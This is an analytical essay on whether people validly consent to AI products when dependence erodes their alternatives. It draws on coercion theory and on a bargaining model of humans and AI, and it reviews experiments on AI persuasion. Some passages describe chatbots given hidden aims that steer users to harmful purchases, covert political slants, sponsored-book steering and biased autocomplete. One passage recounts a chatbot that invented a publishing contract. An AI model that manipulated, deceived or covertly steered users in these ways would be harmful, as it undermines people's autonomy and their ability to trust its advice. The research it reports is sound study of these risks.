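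Price rises are a problem for the statistical baseline. The woman's firm makes her worse off than she was last month, but it would be odd to say every shop that raises its prices is threatening its customers. Harry Frankfurt made this objection to Nozick. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, Frankfurt thought a merchant who raises prices is merely making a poorer offer. Wanting something badly doesn't turn a high price into coercion either. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* gives the example of a first edition of Mill's *On Liberty*, for which the owner can ask a fairly high price even if the buyer's life would be incomplete without it.

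Alan Wertheimer relied on a moral baseline. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, quote the test he later gave with Franklin Miller. A coerces B in a way that invalidates B's consent only if A proposes to violate B's rights or not fulfill an obligation to B, and B has no reasonable alternative to giving in. A patient with acute appendicitis may be in as much danger as the robber's victim, but the surgeon who asks for his consent isn't proposing to violate his rights, so nobody has coerced him. The same is true if the surgeon charges a fee, provided that the patient had no right to free treatment. *Notes to Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists Wertheimer's account and Joseph Raz's 1986 account among those that use a moral baseline.

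The woman's consent is probably valid on this test. She may have no reasonable alternative, but a firm is normally within its rights to raise a price or to stop serving people who reject its terms. The result changes if the firm owes her something. If it had promised to hold the price for two years, or if she has a right to take her old conversations with her, then telling her to accept or lose them is a threat. So the answer depends largely on what users are entitled to, which the theory of coercion doesn't settle.

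A threat can also be unspoken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient whose doctor invites him to join a study, and who fears that his care will suffer if he says no. If the fear is well founded, or the doctor caused it, medical ethicists have normally treated the consent as invalid. Many are suspicious of the consent even when the doctor did nothing to cause the fear, because patients depend heavily on their doctors. A user is in a similar position if she suspects that her assistant will get worse if she refuses to let the firm train on her conversations. A plain promise that it won't would help her.

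### No acceptable alternative

Other philosophers start from the situation of the person choosing. Joel Feinberg thought that an offer can coerce someone when refusing it would mean suffering an unacceptable consequence. In his example, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that could save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg considers the offer coercive even though the millionaire didn't make the child ill and doesn't control the woman's situation in any other way.

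On Serena Olsaretti's general account of voluntariness, someone acts non-voluntarily if they do something because they have no acceptable alternative. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells her story of two cities. Daisy is free to leave her city, but it stands in a desert and she would die on the way, so she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy is not free to leave hers, which has an impassable fence around it, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and has no wish to go. A subscriber with a cancel button is free to leave, as Daisy is, but that doesn't show that the subscriber stays voluntarily.

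Olsaretti judges whether an alternative is acceptable by an objective standard, probably well-being. If the standard were whatever the person is willing to accept, someone who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink would be drinking it non-voluntarily at every party. Colburn narrows Olsaretti's standard. For him, an alternative is unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person, or people whose well-being she treats as her own, and the harm is more than anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. An option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is much better. By this standard, the prospect of losing a convenient assistant wouldn't make the woman's agreement non-voluntary, but the prospect of losing her livelihood might. Her choice is also voluntary if she would have accepted the terms anyway because she likes the assistant, since she then isn't acting only to avoid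 serious harm.

The wider view risks treating too many sick people's consent as involuntary. Some ethicists say that a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky study consents involuntarily, because none of his options are decent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning applies to a very sick rich woman whose only hope is a thoroughly unpleasant drug, yet her doctors plainly do nothing wrong by giving it to her when she asks for it.

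The encyclopedia argues that the poor man's consent can be valid even if he is a victim of injustice and the rich woman only of disease. Its example is the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, after which American military doctors could permissibly amputate crushed legs to save lives, with the patients' consent, even if American meddling in Haitian politics had contributed to the negligent construction that injured them.

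Miller and Wertheimer answer that a lack of options undermines consent only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. The robber's threat does this, because the victim could previously keep both his money and his life. The poor man offered the drug study and the rich woman offered the unpleasant drug keep all the options they had and gain one more.

This seems right about the sick woman, but it may be incomplete about the poor man. If the investigators gave him the drug whether or not he joined, his decision about the study would seem more voluntary than it was. Millum and Garnett try to explain what is bad about his position without calling his consent invalid. They accept Wertheimer's test for coercion that undermines consent, and add a separate notion, coercion as subjection. A person is subjected in this sense when she does something as her only way to avoid an outcome she finds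 unacceptable, someone else got her to do it by helping to make it the only way, and that person's reasons don't also motivate her. In their example, people with HIV who can't get treatment elsewhere join a study that provides it. They join to stay alive, while the researchers want to study immune disorders. Having to serve someone else's purpose harms the patients, but their consent is valid and the study is clearly permissible.

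*Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* also holds that people can choose voluntarily in unwelcome circumstances, since practically every voluntary agreement comes with conditions. Not every condition is fair, though. On Millum and Garnett's view, how far a deal subjects someone depends on how bad the alternative is, so paying desperate people less doesn't make the deal less coercive, and a larger payment can help compensate them for the harm. The woman in version three fits their description closely, because she wants to keep her job and the firm wants her money and her data. If they are right, she has given valid consent to a deal that is bad for her in one respect, and the firm has a reason to offer her better terms than it offers people who could easily leave.

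### Options that the product wore away

Miller and Wertheimer's answer works well for offers between strangers, but it is harder to apply to a provider that has been part of someone's life for a year. Suppose the firm never threatened the woman, but its product gradually reduced what she would have without it. Taken literally, their answer implies that this does not undermine her consent, because the losses came earlier, during sessions she welcomed, and the new terms removed nothing on the day she saw them.

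David Zimmerman's view comes closest to covering this case. Nozick had argued that offering a badly paid job to someone who would otherwise starve is not coercive, because the employers are acting within their rights. Zimmerman (1981) rejected that argument in *Coercive wage offers*. As Kiener explains his position, an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other from being better off, for example by offering poor wages while blocking them from working elsewhere. A firm that bought its only rival and shut it down would fit this description, but a firm whose assistant was simply good company would not, since it did nothing to stop the woman from phoning her friends. The difficult case is a firm that tests several versions of its assistant, finds that one leaves users less able to manage alone, and releases that version because those users stay longer.

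One could extend Miller and Wertheimer's answer by judging the year's conduct and the new terms together, and asking whether the firm unfairly reduced her options at any point. Dougherty's principle supports this extension, because the firm is relying on her choice even though its own failure towards her helps explain why she made it. But the case of the Haitian patients is a problem for it. If their consent was valid even where the rescuers' own country was partly to blame for their injuries, then contributing to someone's plight can't always disqualify a party from receiving that person's consent.

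The difference may lie in what the consent is for. The Haitian patients agreed to the help itself. If the doctors had demanded the deeds to their houses before operating, the patients' consent to surgery would still have been valid, but few people would think the transfer of the deeds was. The sick woman's drug is like the surgery, because nobody could give her the cure without the unpleasantness. Permission to train on private conversations isn't part of the help an assistant gives, and the firm could run the service without it. So if a provider unfairly made someone dependent on its product, her consent to keep receiving the product may be valid while her consent to the extra condition is weak. The firm could largely fix this by letting people who refuse the condition keep the service on otherwise unchanged terms. Prices are harder to judge this way, because the service costs money to run.

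Medical researchers have faced a related problem in trials that give heroin to people addicted to it. *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research* considers participants who can no longer bear to buy the drug on the street and for whom abstinence isn't an option. They may believe they have to join the trial, in which case their consent could count as non-voluntary. On this account, they are constrained by the circumstances of their addiction and their beliefs about their alternatives, rather than by the craving for heroin. The argument is hypothetical, because the paper has no evidence of how such people decide. Still, it suggests that dependence on an AI could undermine the consent of someone who thinks clearly, by making refusal unbearable. An AI firm may also have created the dependence it profits from, whereas the heroin researchers didn't cause the addiction.

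### What she would have if she refused

People will accept worse terms when their outside option gets worse. Suppose a service is worth 10 to a user and doing without it is worth 6. She will accept terms under which she loses up to 4, in money, privacy or anything else, because at a loss of 4 she is left with 6 either way. If a year later the service is still worth 10 but doing without it is worth only 2, she will accept a loss of up to 8.

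Her willingness to pay has doubled although the service hasn't improved. It would also have doubled if the service had risen in value to 14 and her outside option had stayed at 6.

| | Service | Doing without it | Highest cost she accepts | What that leaves her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| The service improves | 14 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Her outside option falls | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

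A firm that looks only at its revenue can't tell the last two rows apart. In both cases customers put up with terms they would once have rejected, and hardly anyone cancels. If the service improves, even the harshest terms a user would accept leave her as well off as before she signed up. If her outside option gets worse, terms that cost between 4 and 8 leave her worse off than before she signed up, even though accepting them is still her best choice. High prices and loyal customers are therefore poor evidence that people are glad to have a product.

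Such a fall is a collapse only if it makes refusing unacceptable to her. Suppose that anything below 3 would be unacceptable. After a fall from 6 to 4, refusing would be worse for her but still acceptable. A fall to 2 would leave her no acceptable way to refuse, and this is where the dispute over "no choice" situations begins. Colburn would set the threshold by serious harm rather than by how she feels.

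The sociologist Richard Emerson described the same relationship in terms of power. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, summarise his 1962 rule that one party's power over another grows as the other depends more on resources the first controls, and shrinks as the other gains alternatives. The user's dependence here is the gap between having the service and doing without it, which grows from 4 to 8. The firm's dependence on her hasn't changed, because it would still lose only one of its many subscriptions if she left.

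### How the outside option falls

The most obvious loss is skill. Someone who hasn't written her own reports for a year will find it slow and unpleasant to start again, and experimenters have begun to measure such losses. She may also lose confidence. Dorri and Zwick suggest that people who keep asking an AI what they decided last time, or what usually works for them, may come to think they can't manage without it. Colburn describes a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber because she wrongly believes his gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily on Olsaretti's definition, which depends on her reason for acting. A user who wrongly believes she couldn't cope without the AI is in the same position. Better information might restore her freedom to refuse, but it won't help someone who really has lost the skill.

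If a user has come to love an AI companion, giving it up now means grief that she wouldn't have faced before they met. Her friends may also have stopped calling, in which case she can't go back to her evenings with them, and cancelling would leave her without any of this company. She might also stop wanting evenings with her friends, as Elster's fox stopped wanting the grapes it couldn't reach. She would then feel the loss less, but refusing would be no easier.

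A third kind of loss comes from records that can't be moved. An assistant that someone has used for years holds records of her plans, habits and troubles, including things she has forgotten. Dorri and Zwick argue that if she can't take that history to another provider, switching means losing her memory of the relationship as well as a tool. They compare this with the ordinary difficulty of changing platforms and think the difficulty becomes psychological when the records are intimate. They propose hypotheses for others to test and report no data of their own. A firm could undo this loss more easily than the others by letting users export their histories in a form that a rival can read.

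Other people's decisions can also worsen the outside option. A clinic that replaces its receptionists with a chatbot takes away the option of asking a person, even from patients who never use the chatbot. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) describes a commercial example. In January 2025 Google built its AI features into its business plans for email, documents and meetings, and charged customers $2 a month more. Customers could still leave Google altogether, but they could not opt out of the AI and keep their email. Businesses also get stuck with their AI model suppliers. The paper explains that a company that has tuned its product to one model may have to retrain and re-test everything to switch, and that the few large providers can set terms without negotiation.

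Finally, other people's adoption of AI can make it harder to abstain even when no service disappears. If employers expect reports in an hour because AI can draft them that fast, a person who writes her own now looks slow, though she is as skilled as before. No single firm caused this, so it would be hard to say that any offer unfairly curtailed her options. Miller and Wertheimer would presumably regard her consent as valid, while Olsaretti would ask whether refusing now threatens her livelihood.

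These changes mostly happen slowly, often without anyone deciding on them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who distinguished three ways of entering a new stage of life. A person who opts makes a large and often irreversible decision herself, knowing that she is giving up another life. A person who converts has new values thrust on her. A person who drifts enters the new stage through inertia. Ji argues that AI systems can move people towards drift or conversion while they still appear to be opting. This can happen even when people have many options and don't feel coerced, because the system has already influenced which futures seem realistic.

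Ji's most extreme case is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place to meet an agent and sign it. No agent came, because the chatbot had invented the whole thing. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversations and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. In Ji's other example, which involves no deception, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reorganising the junior jobs the degree was supposed to lead to.

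Drifting doesn't invalidate consent by itself. Many people drift into careers and marriages, and Ji accepts that such a life may turn out well. But the idea helps explain what is odd about the woman's position. The important change in her life was becoming unable to do without the assistant, and nobody asked her about that. The firm asked her to agree to a price and a training setting only once she depended on the assistant too much to refuse.

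### Bargains that leave one side worse off

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a similar problem on a far larger scale, between the human population and the population of AI systems. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni challenges the hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms simply because they need each other. Mohseni doesn't discuss consent, so any conclusions about it drawn from the model are inferences.

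It depends on the distinction between the no-interaction baseline and the disagreement point. The no-interaction baseline is how well off each side would be if they had never dealt with each other (the woman's original 6 in the arithmetic above). The disagreement point is how well off each side will be if they fail to agree now (her later 2). Bargaining protects people only against falling below the disagreement point.

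Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but each extra bit adds less than the one before. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI then raises s to 4, humans need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because 1 − e^(−4 × 0.25) is also about 0.632.

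Suppose the AI cares only about its own output, but needs human labour and institutions to be fully productive. To sustain them, it must leave humans at least a tenth of the resources. If it leaves them less, its productivity halves. If bargaining fails, the AI takes everything and produces half of its maximum. Humans then lose 30% of their earlier payoff of 0.632, perhaps in a conflict or because the AI competes with them for land and energy. Their payoff from refusing is therefore 0.7 × 0.632, or 0.442.

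| Human share of resources | Human payoff | AI output (fraction of its maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.442 | 0.500 |
| 0.146 | 0.442 | 0.854 |
| 0.25 | 0.632 | 0.750 |
| 0.40 | 0.798 | 0.600 |
| 0.50 | 0.865 | 0.500 |

Any share between 0.25 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off than if they had never met. Which share they settle on depends on bargaining power, meaning advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. If the AI has all the bargaining power, humans get the smallest share they would accept, about 0.146. This gives them 0.442, which is 30% below where they started but exactly what they would get by refusing. If the AI had slightly less bargaining power, humans would have a clear reason to accept, because they would do slightly better than by refusing, though still worse than where they started.

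The result is starker if humans lose more by refusing. Suppose they would lose 60% of their old payoff without an agreement, leaving them with 0.253. The AI still has to give them a tenth of the resources to keep them working, which is worth 0.330 to them. Humans now clearly gain by agreeing and might well be relieved to do so, although they get only about half their payoff before AI.

The model's conclusions depend on its inputs. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need humans less, bargain harder and be harder to hurt, and conflict will harm humans more. If the AI in the example could do four fifths rather than half of its work without humans, no share would leave both sides above their baselines. Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62.3% of them, some share would have benefited both sides, but when the AI did not care about humans,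 the bargain benefited both in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

An AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials leaves them with less, so refusing can hurt them even without a war. If an AI that doesn't need humans left them alone instead, Mohseni accepts that they would keep their baseline and lose nothing by refusing.

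Another objection is that AI will make the economy so large that supporting humans takes only a small part of it. This is partly right while the AI still needs humans. If s rose to 12 in the example, the minimum share of a tenth would be worth 0.699, which is above the baseline. But once the AI no longer needs human work, it has no reason of its own to give humans even that share. Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share, but only up to the value of human cooperation, which is half of the resources in the example and nothing once the AI is fully independent.

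Laws might protect people instead, but Mohseni argues that laws backed by human leverage weaken as that leverage shrinks. Laws that outlast it, on this argument, need either an enforcer who cares about humans or an AI built to obey those laws. People would still have to secure such an enforcer or AI, although they already rely on enforcers they couldn't personally defeat.

Some of this carries over to individual agreements. Accepting a deal can be better for both sides than refusing it, even if one of them would have been better off had they never met. So the fact that a user keeps renewing doesn't show that her relationship with a firm has been good for her. But her consent isn't invalid just because she is worse off than the baseline of never having met the firm. People who regret taking up a career can still validly sign their next contract. Mohseni also doesn't claim that the baseline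 is the right standard for judging a relationship. To decide whether her consent is valid, we would still have to know how refusing became so bad for her and who was responsible.

Mohseni also shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI depends on what they supply. Individual subscribers seem to be in much the same position, since a firm may need users without needing any particular user. Mohseni shows too that a promise about future terms can prevent a breakdown, and argues that the weaker side should secure it while it still has leverage. This suggests that the time for the woman to ask for a price cap and a right to export her conversations was the day she signed up, when doing without the assistant was still worth 6 to her. But she was unlikely to think of it then, because she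 had no reason to expect to need either.

### When a whole society's alternatives shrink

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument about institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Mohseni summarises it, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. Automation would remove that reliance, and so remove one reason they serve people. Mohseni compares this with the finding that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them.

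The argument holds only if AI replaces most of what people contribute, which may not happen. New kinds of work for humans might keep appearing, and institutions would then still need people. Matthew Barnett has also argued that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. This offers some reassurance about violence but less about neglect, because a government can stop listening to people without wishing them harm.

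A gradual process is a problem for consent because people might properly agree to every step, yet nobody can accept or refuse the combined result. A manager automates a department, a customer picks the cheaper service, and a patient prefers the chatbot because it answers at night. Each of them may be well informed, free to refuse and better off for accepting. But together their choices worsen the outside options of everyone else, including people who never agreed to anything. Someone who decided to have nothing to do with AI would still have to find work, see a doctor and deal with the government in a world that other people's consent had produced.

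## Experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

Experiments are needed to find out whether AI systems influence people in ways that philosophers consider objectionable, and how strong that influence is. Researchers usually assign people at random to different chatbots and then compare their opinions or choices. Few then tell people what the chatbot was doing and ask them again, so most of the results provide only indirect evidence about consent.

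### Agents with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI adviser that was sometimes instructed to work against them. Each participant went through three scenarios, about either purchases or emotional problems. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For example, a shopper looking for a fitness tracker could pick one that suited the request, one that exceeded the budget, one that looked cheap but needed a subscription, or one that resembled an online scam. Someone in conflict with a close friend could work on the problem, withdraw, vent or blame themselves.

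Participants rated the options, discussed them with the adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden aim, with instructions that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same aim plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, urgency and guilt trips.

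| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The purchase figures come from the paper's abstract, but its results section has 28.3% for the neutral adviser and 61.4% for the one with only a hidden aim. The gap between those two was therefore about 27 points by the abstract's figures, or about 33 by the results section's. People with a manipulative adviser also missed out on good advice. In the purchase scenarios, 31.7% of decisions shifted to the good option with the neutral adviser, compared with only about 5% with either manipulative adviser.

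The list of tactics probably added so little because the adviser without it already had a profile of the user's personality and instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and weak points before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o's training data surely included guilt trips, so the list mostly named things the model could already do. The tactics may also have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of the people who talked to the adviser with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% for the adviser that had only the hidden aim. But the trial split its 233 participants into six groups of roughly 39, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage from the list.

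*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found similar results, with exceptions. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, and another had instructions to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear. A comparison group read cards that were slanted in the same direction. In conversations about public policy, the version told to use manipulative cues did so in 30.3% of its replies and the other version in 8.8%, yet both changed people's views equally often, and more often than the cards did. On health, the version told to use the cues changed more minds than the other version or the cards did.

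Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief. People may resist pressure once they notice it, or the model may have used fear when its other arguments were already failing. Either way, a model with a hidden aim seems to influence people mostly through ordinary-looking choices about what to mention and what to leave out. Such influence is hard to police because a rule against guilt trips wouldn't cover it.

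Models seem to use flattery often when their tactics are not prescribed. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of the replies from Sabour and colleagues' tactical adviser were aimed at making the user feel good, and only 5.1% at making the user feel guilty. Some replies that fitted none of the listed tactics reassured people and reinforced their existing views. Fewer than one in ten of those users mentioned an ulterior motive. The trial can't show that flattery changed anyone's judgement, because the adviser mixed its methods and the adviser without the list of tactics was just as effective. To isolate the effect of flattery, researchers would have to give two groups the same advice and add praise for only one.

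The scenarios were also hypothetical. Nobody bought a fitness tracker or had really quarrelled with a friend, and participants judged what would suit an imaginary user with a ready-made request. Their ratings are therefore closer to beliefs about which option fits the request than to preferences of their own. People might take more care with their own money, or less care when they are truly upset. To protect people with physical or mental health conditions, Sabour and colleagues also excluded them from the trial, though they may be the easiest to influence. The trial does show that advisers with a hidden aim can distort people's judgement, since they led participants to options that plainly failed the request. The researchers explained the hidden aim to participants at the end, after collecting the ratings they report.

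### Out-arguing the experts

An AI can also change minds by arguing openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people talked to a persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

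Compared with the control group, the AI models moved opinion by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8.3, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare, and the best of them could win £1,000. Coaching them on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the AI had to write messages as short as the debaters' and take as long over them, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

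At full speed the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. The total number of claims predicted how far participants' views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

That makes it hard to say whether these people changed their minds for good reasons. The arguments were made openly and nobody exploited their loneliness or guilt, but few people could assess 37 claims in 15 minutes. An assistant that answered every doubt about a new contract this way might leave its user feeling well informed even if she understood little more than before.

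The fourth experiment measured real donations to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

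When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they no longer found a detectable difference in what people gave. The AI's effect on political attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. It seems the AI got people to give on the day without changing how much they cared about the charity. However, the follow-up measured only what people gave, and someone who gave nothing the second time didn't necessarily regret the first gift.

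An AI may also change how sure people are of their views without changing which side they are on. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots were instructed to weaken or strengthen people's political views. They lowered people's confidence but never raised it, and the effects lasted up to 21 days. Akbulut and colleagues, however, found that their model strengthened existing views more than the cards did, so the result may depend on the topic or on what the AI is compared with. Lower confidence matters for consent because a user who has become unsure of her own opinion may find it easier to go along with a request.

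### Is hidden influence stronger?

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion outside the laboratory. People often fear this kind of influence most because they assume nobody can resist what they can't see. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version with secret instructions about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. If a conversation touched on jobs or money, the chatbot was told to add a sentence or two against the user's view of the policy, at most once per conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single conversation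 at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

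This result is weaker evidence against hidden influence than it looks, because the covert group had much less exposure to the argument. Four in ten people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to the service that steered everyone towards economic topics. When the covert chatbot raised the policy, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured. They dropped a planned second survey because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted.

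Velez and colleagues tried to account for some of this. Among people whom the covert arguments actually reached, they estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. The estimate rises to 0.14 for people who'd had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours, though those people may have differed in other ways. In a side experiment, they tested a hidden slant over a full conversation by paying participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to be positive about it. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with people who got a balanced discussion, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work reasonably well when people spend time on the topic. In everyday use they rarely do, and they would soon notice if a chatbot kept changing the subject to basic income. Even with the restrained version,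 users found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less keen to go on using it.

A shopping experiment compares hidden and open influence more fairly, because all participants had the same task. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so there was no reason to expect those books to suit people better than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

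| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in people keeping their book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
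| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

A chatbot told to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, because the model had to tone down its sales talk. Keeping the sponsorship secret, on the other hand, gained the seller little. The version with warnings and labels did almost as well as the one without, and the difference of 5.7 points could be chance. (The researchers tested the labelled and concealed versions two weeks after the others, on new participants, so these comparisons are slightly less secure.)

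The persuasion worked largely by making the alternatives look worse. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the model attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence. The models occasionally made false claims, but the persuasion mostly didn't depend on them. Shoppers could reject the recommendation, but they chose from a biased account of the options, which is closer to bypassing their judgement than to giving them reasons.

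There isn't much support for the idea that hidden influence is the strongest kind, but that doesn't make it the least worrying for consent. In an open argument, a person can say that she isn't convinced or end the conversation, a chance she never gets if she absorbs a slant over eight weeks, however slightly it moves her. Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and the participants agreed to take part. But that permission is very general, like agreeing to "service improvement", and it would be odd to treat it as consent to every later remark.

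### Writing assistants

Software can also influence people without appearing to argue. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text biased towards one answer. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

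A follow-up used subjects on which people have firmer views. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had 2,582 people write with biased autocomplete suggestions, and again their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neither a warning before the task nor a debriefing after it reduced the shift, which surprised the researchers because both usually help against misinformation.

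*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing about an issue normally search their memory for things to say. With an opinionated assistant, they instead evaluated and elaborated on what it had just proposed. They still used their judgement, but on the assistant's ideas, and thoughts they would have had on their own may never have come up. If that is right, it isn't surprising that debriefing fails. Learning that the assistant was biased doesn't give a writer the arguments she never thought of, and by then she has written a paragraph of reasons for her new view, which feel like her own.

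These attitudes pass Colburn's test of surviving disclosure, but it would be hard to call them independent. However, the experiments concern beliefs about public questions, and none of the participants agreed to anything because of those beliefs.

Writers sometimes also accept AI text that they know misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI help, and 11,091 others guessed what the writers were like. With AI help, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent and more privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. They may have knowingly made an acceptable trade-off. When the researchers trained models to distort less, users accepted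 the text less often. A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its suggestions would therefore have a reason to leave the distortions in.

### Warnings and labels

Disclosure is the obvious remedy, but the results are mixed, partly because notices differ in what they disclose. Some disclose only that a machine wrote the text. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinions by almost 10 points with or without such a label, although most participants believed the labels. An AI label can even make people more receptive. In research described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing argument when they thought it came from an AI rather than a person.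 They may assume that a machine has no stake in the matter, but the company behind it may have one.

The labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop revealed a commercial motive, but people still mostly followed the recommendations. The researchers suggest that shoppers noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this to the chatbot's praise for them or its lukewarm remarks about the other books. A label on a sponsored book does not disclose how the chatbot has described the others.

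A blunter warning did make ChatGPT less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other political party, and one version of this warning included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

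This warning may not have protected anybody. ChatGPT had been instructed to stay truthful and was defending the standard view among economists, so people who discounted what it told them may have rejected good arguments. To support informed consent, a notice would have to make people less receptive to slanted advice without making them less receptive to sound advice. An experiment can only show this if it includes both kinds of advice.

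### A trial of consent itself

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitude change after forced exposure, but not whether people consider the influence legitimate. The bookshop experiment comes closest to measuring this. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them which books were sponsored and how the chatbot had promoted them, and offered the same choice again.

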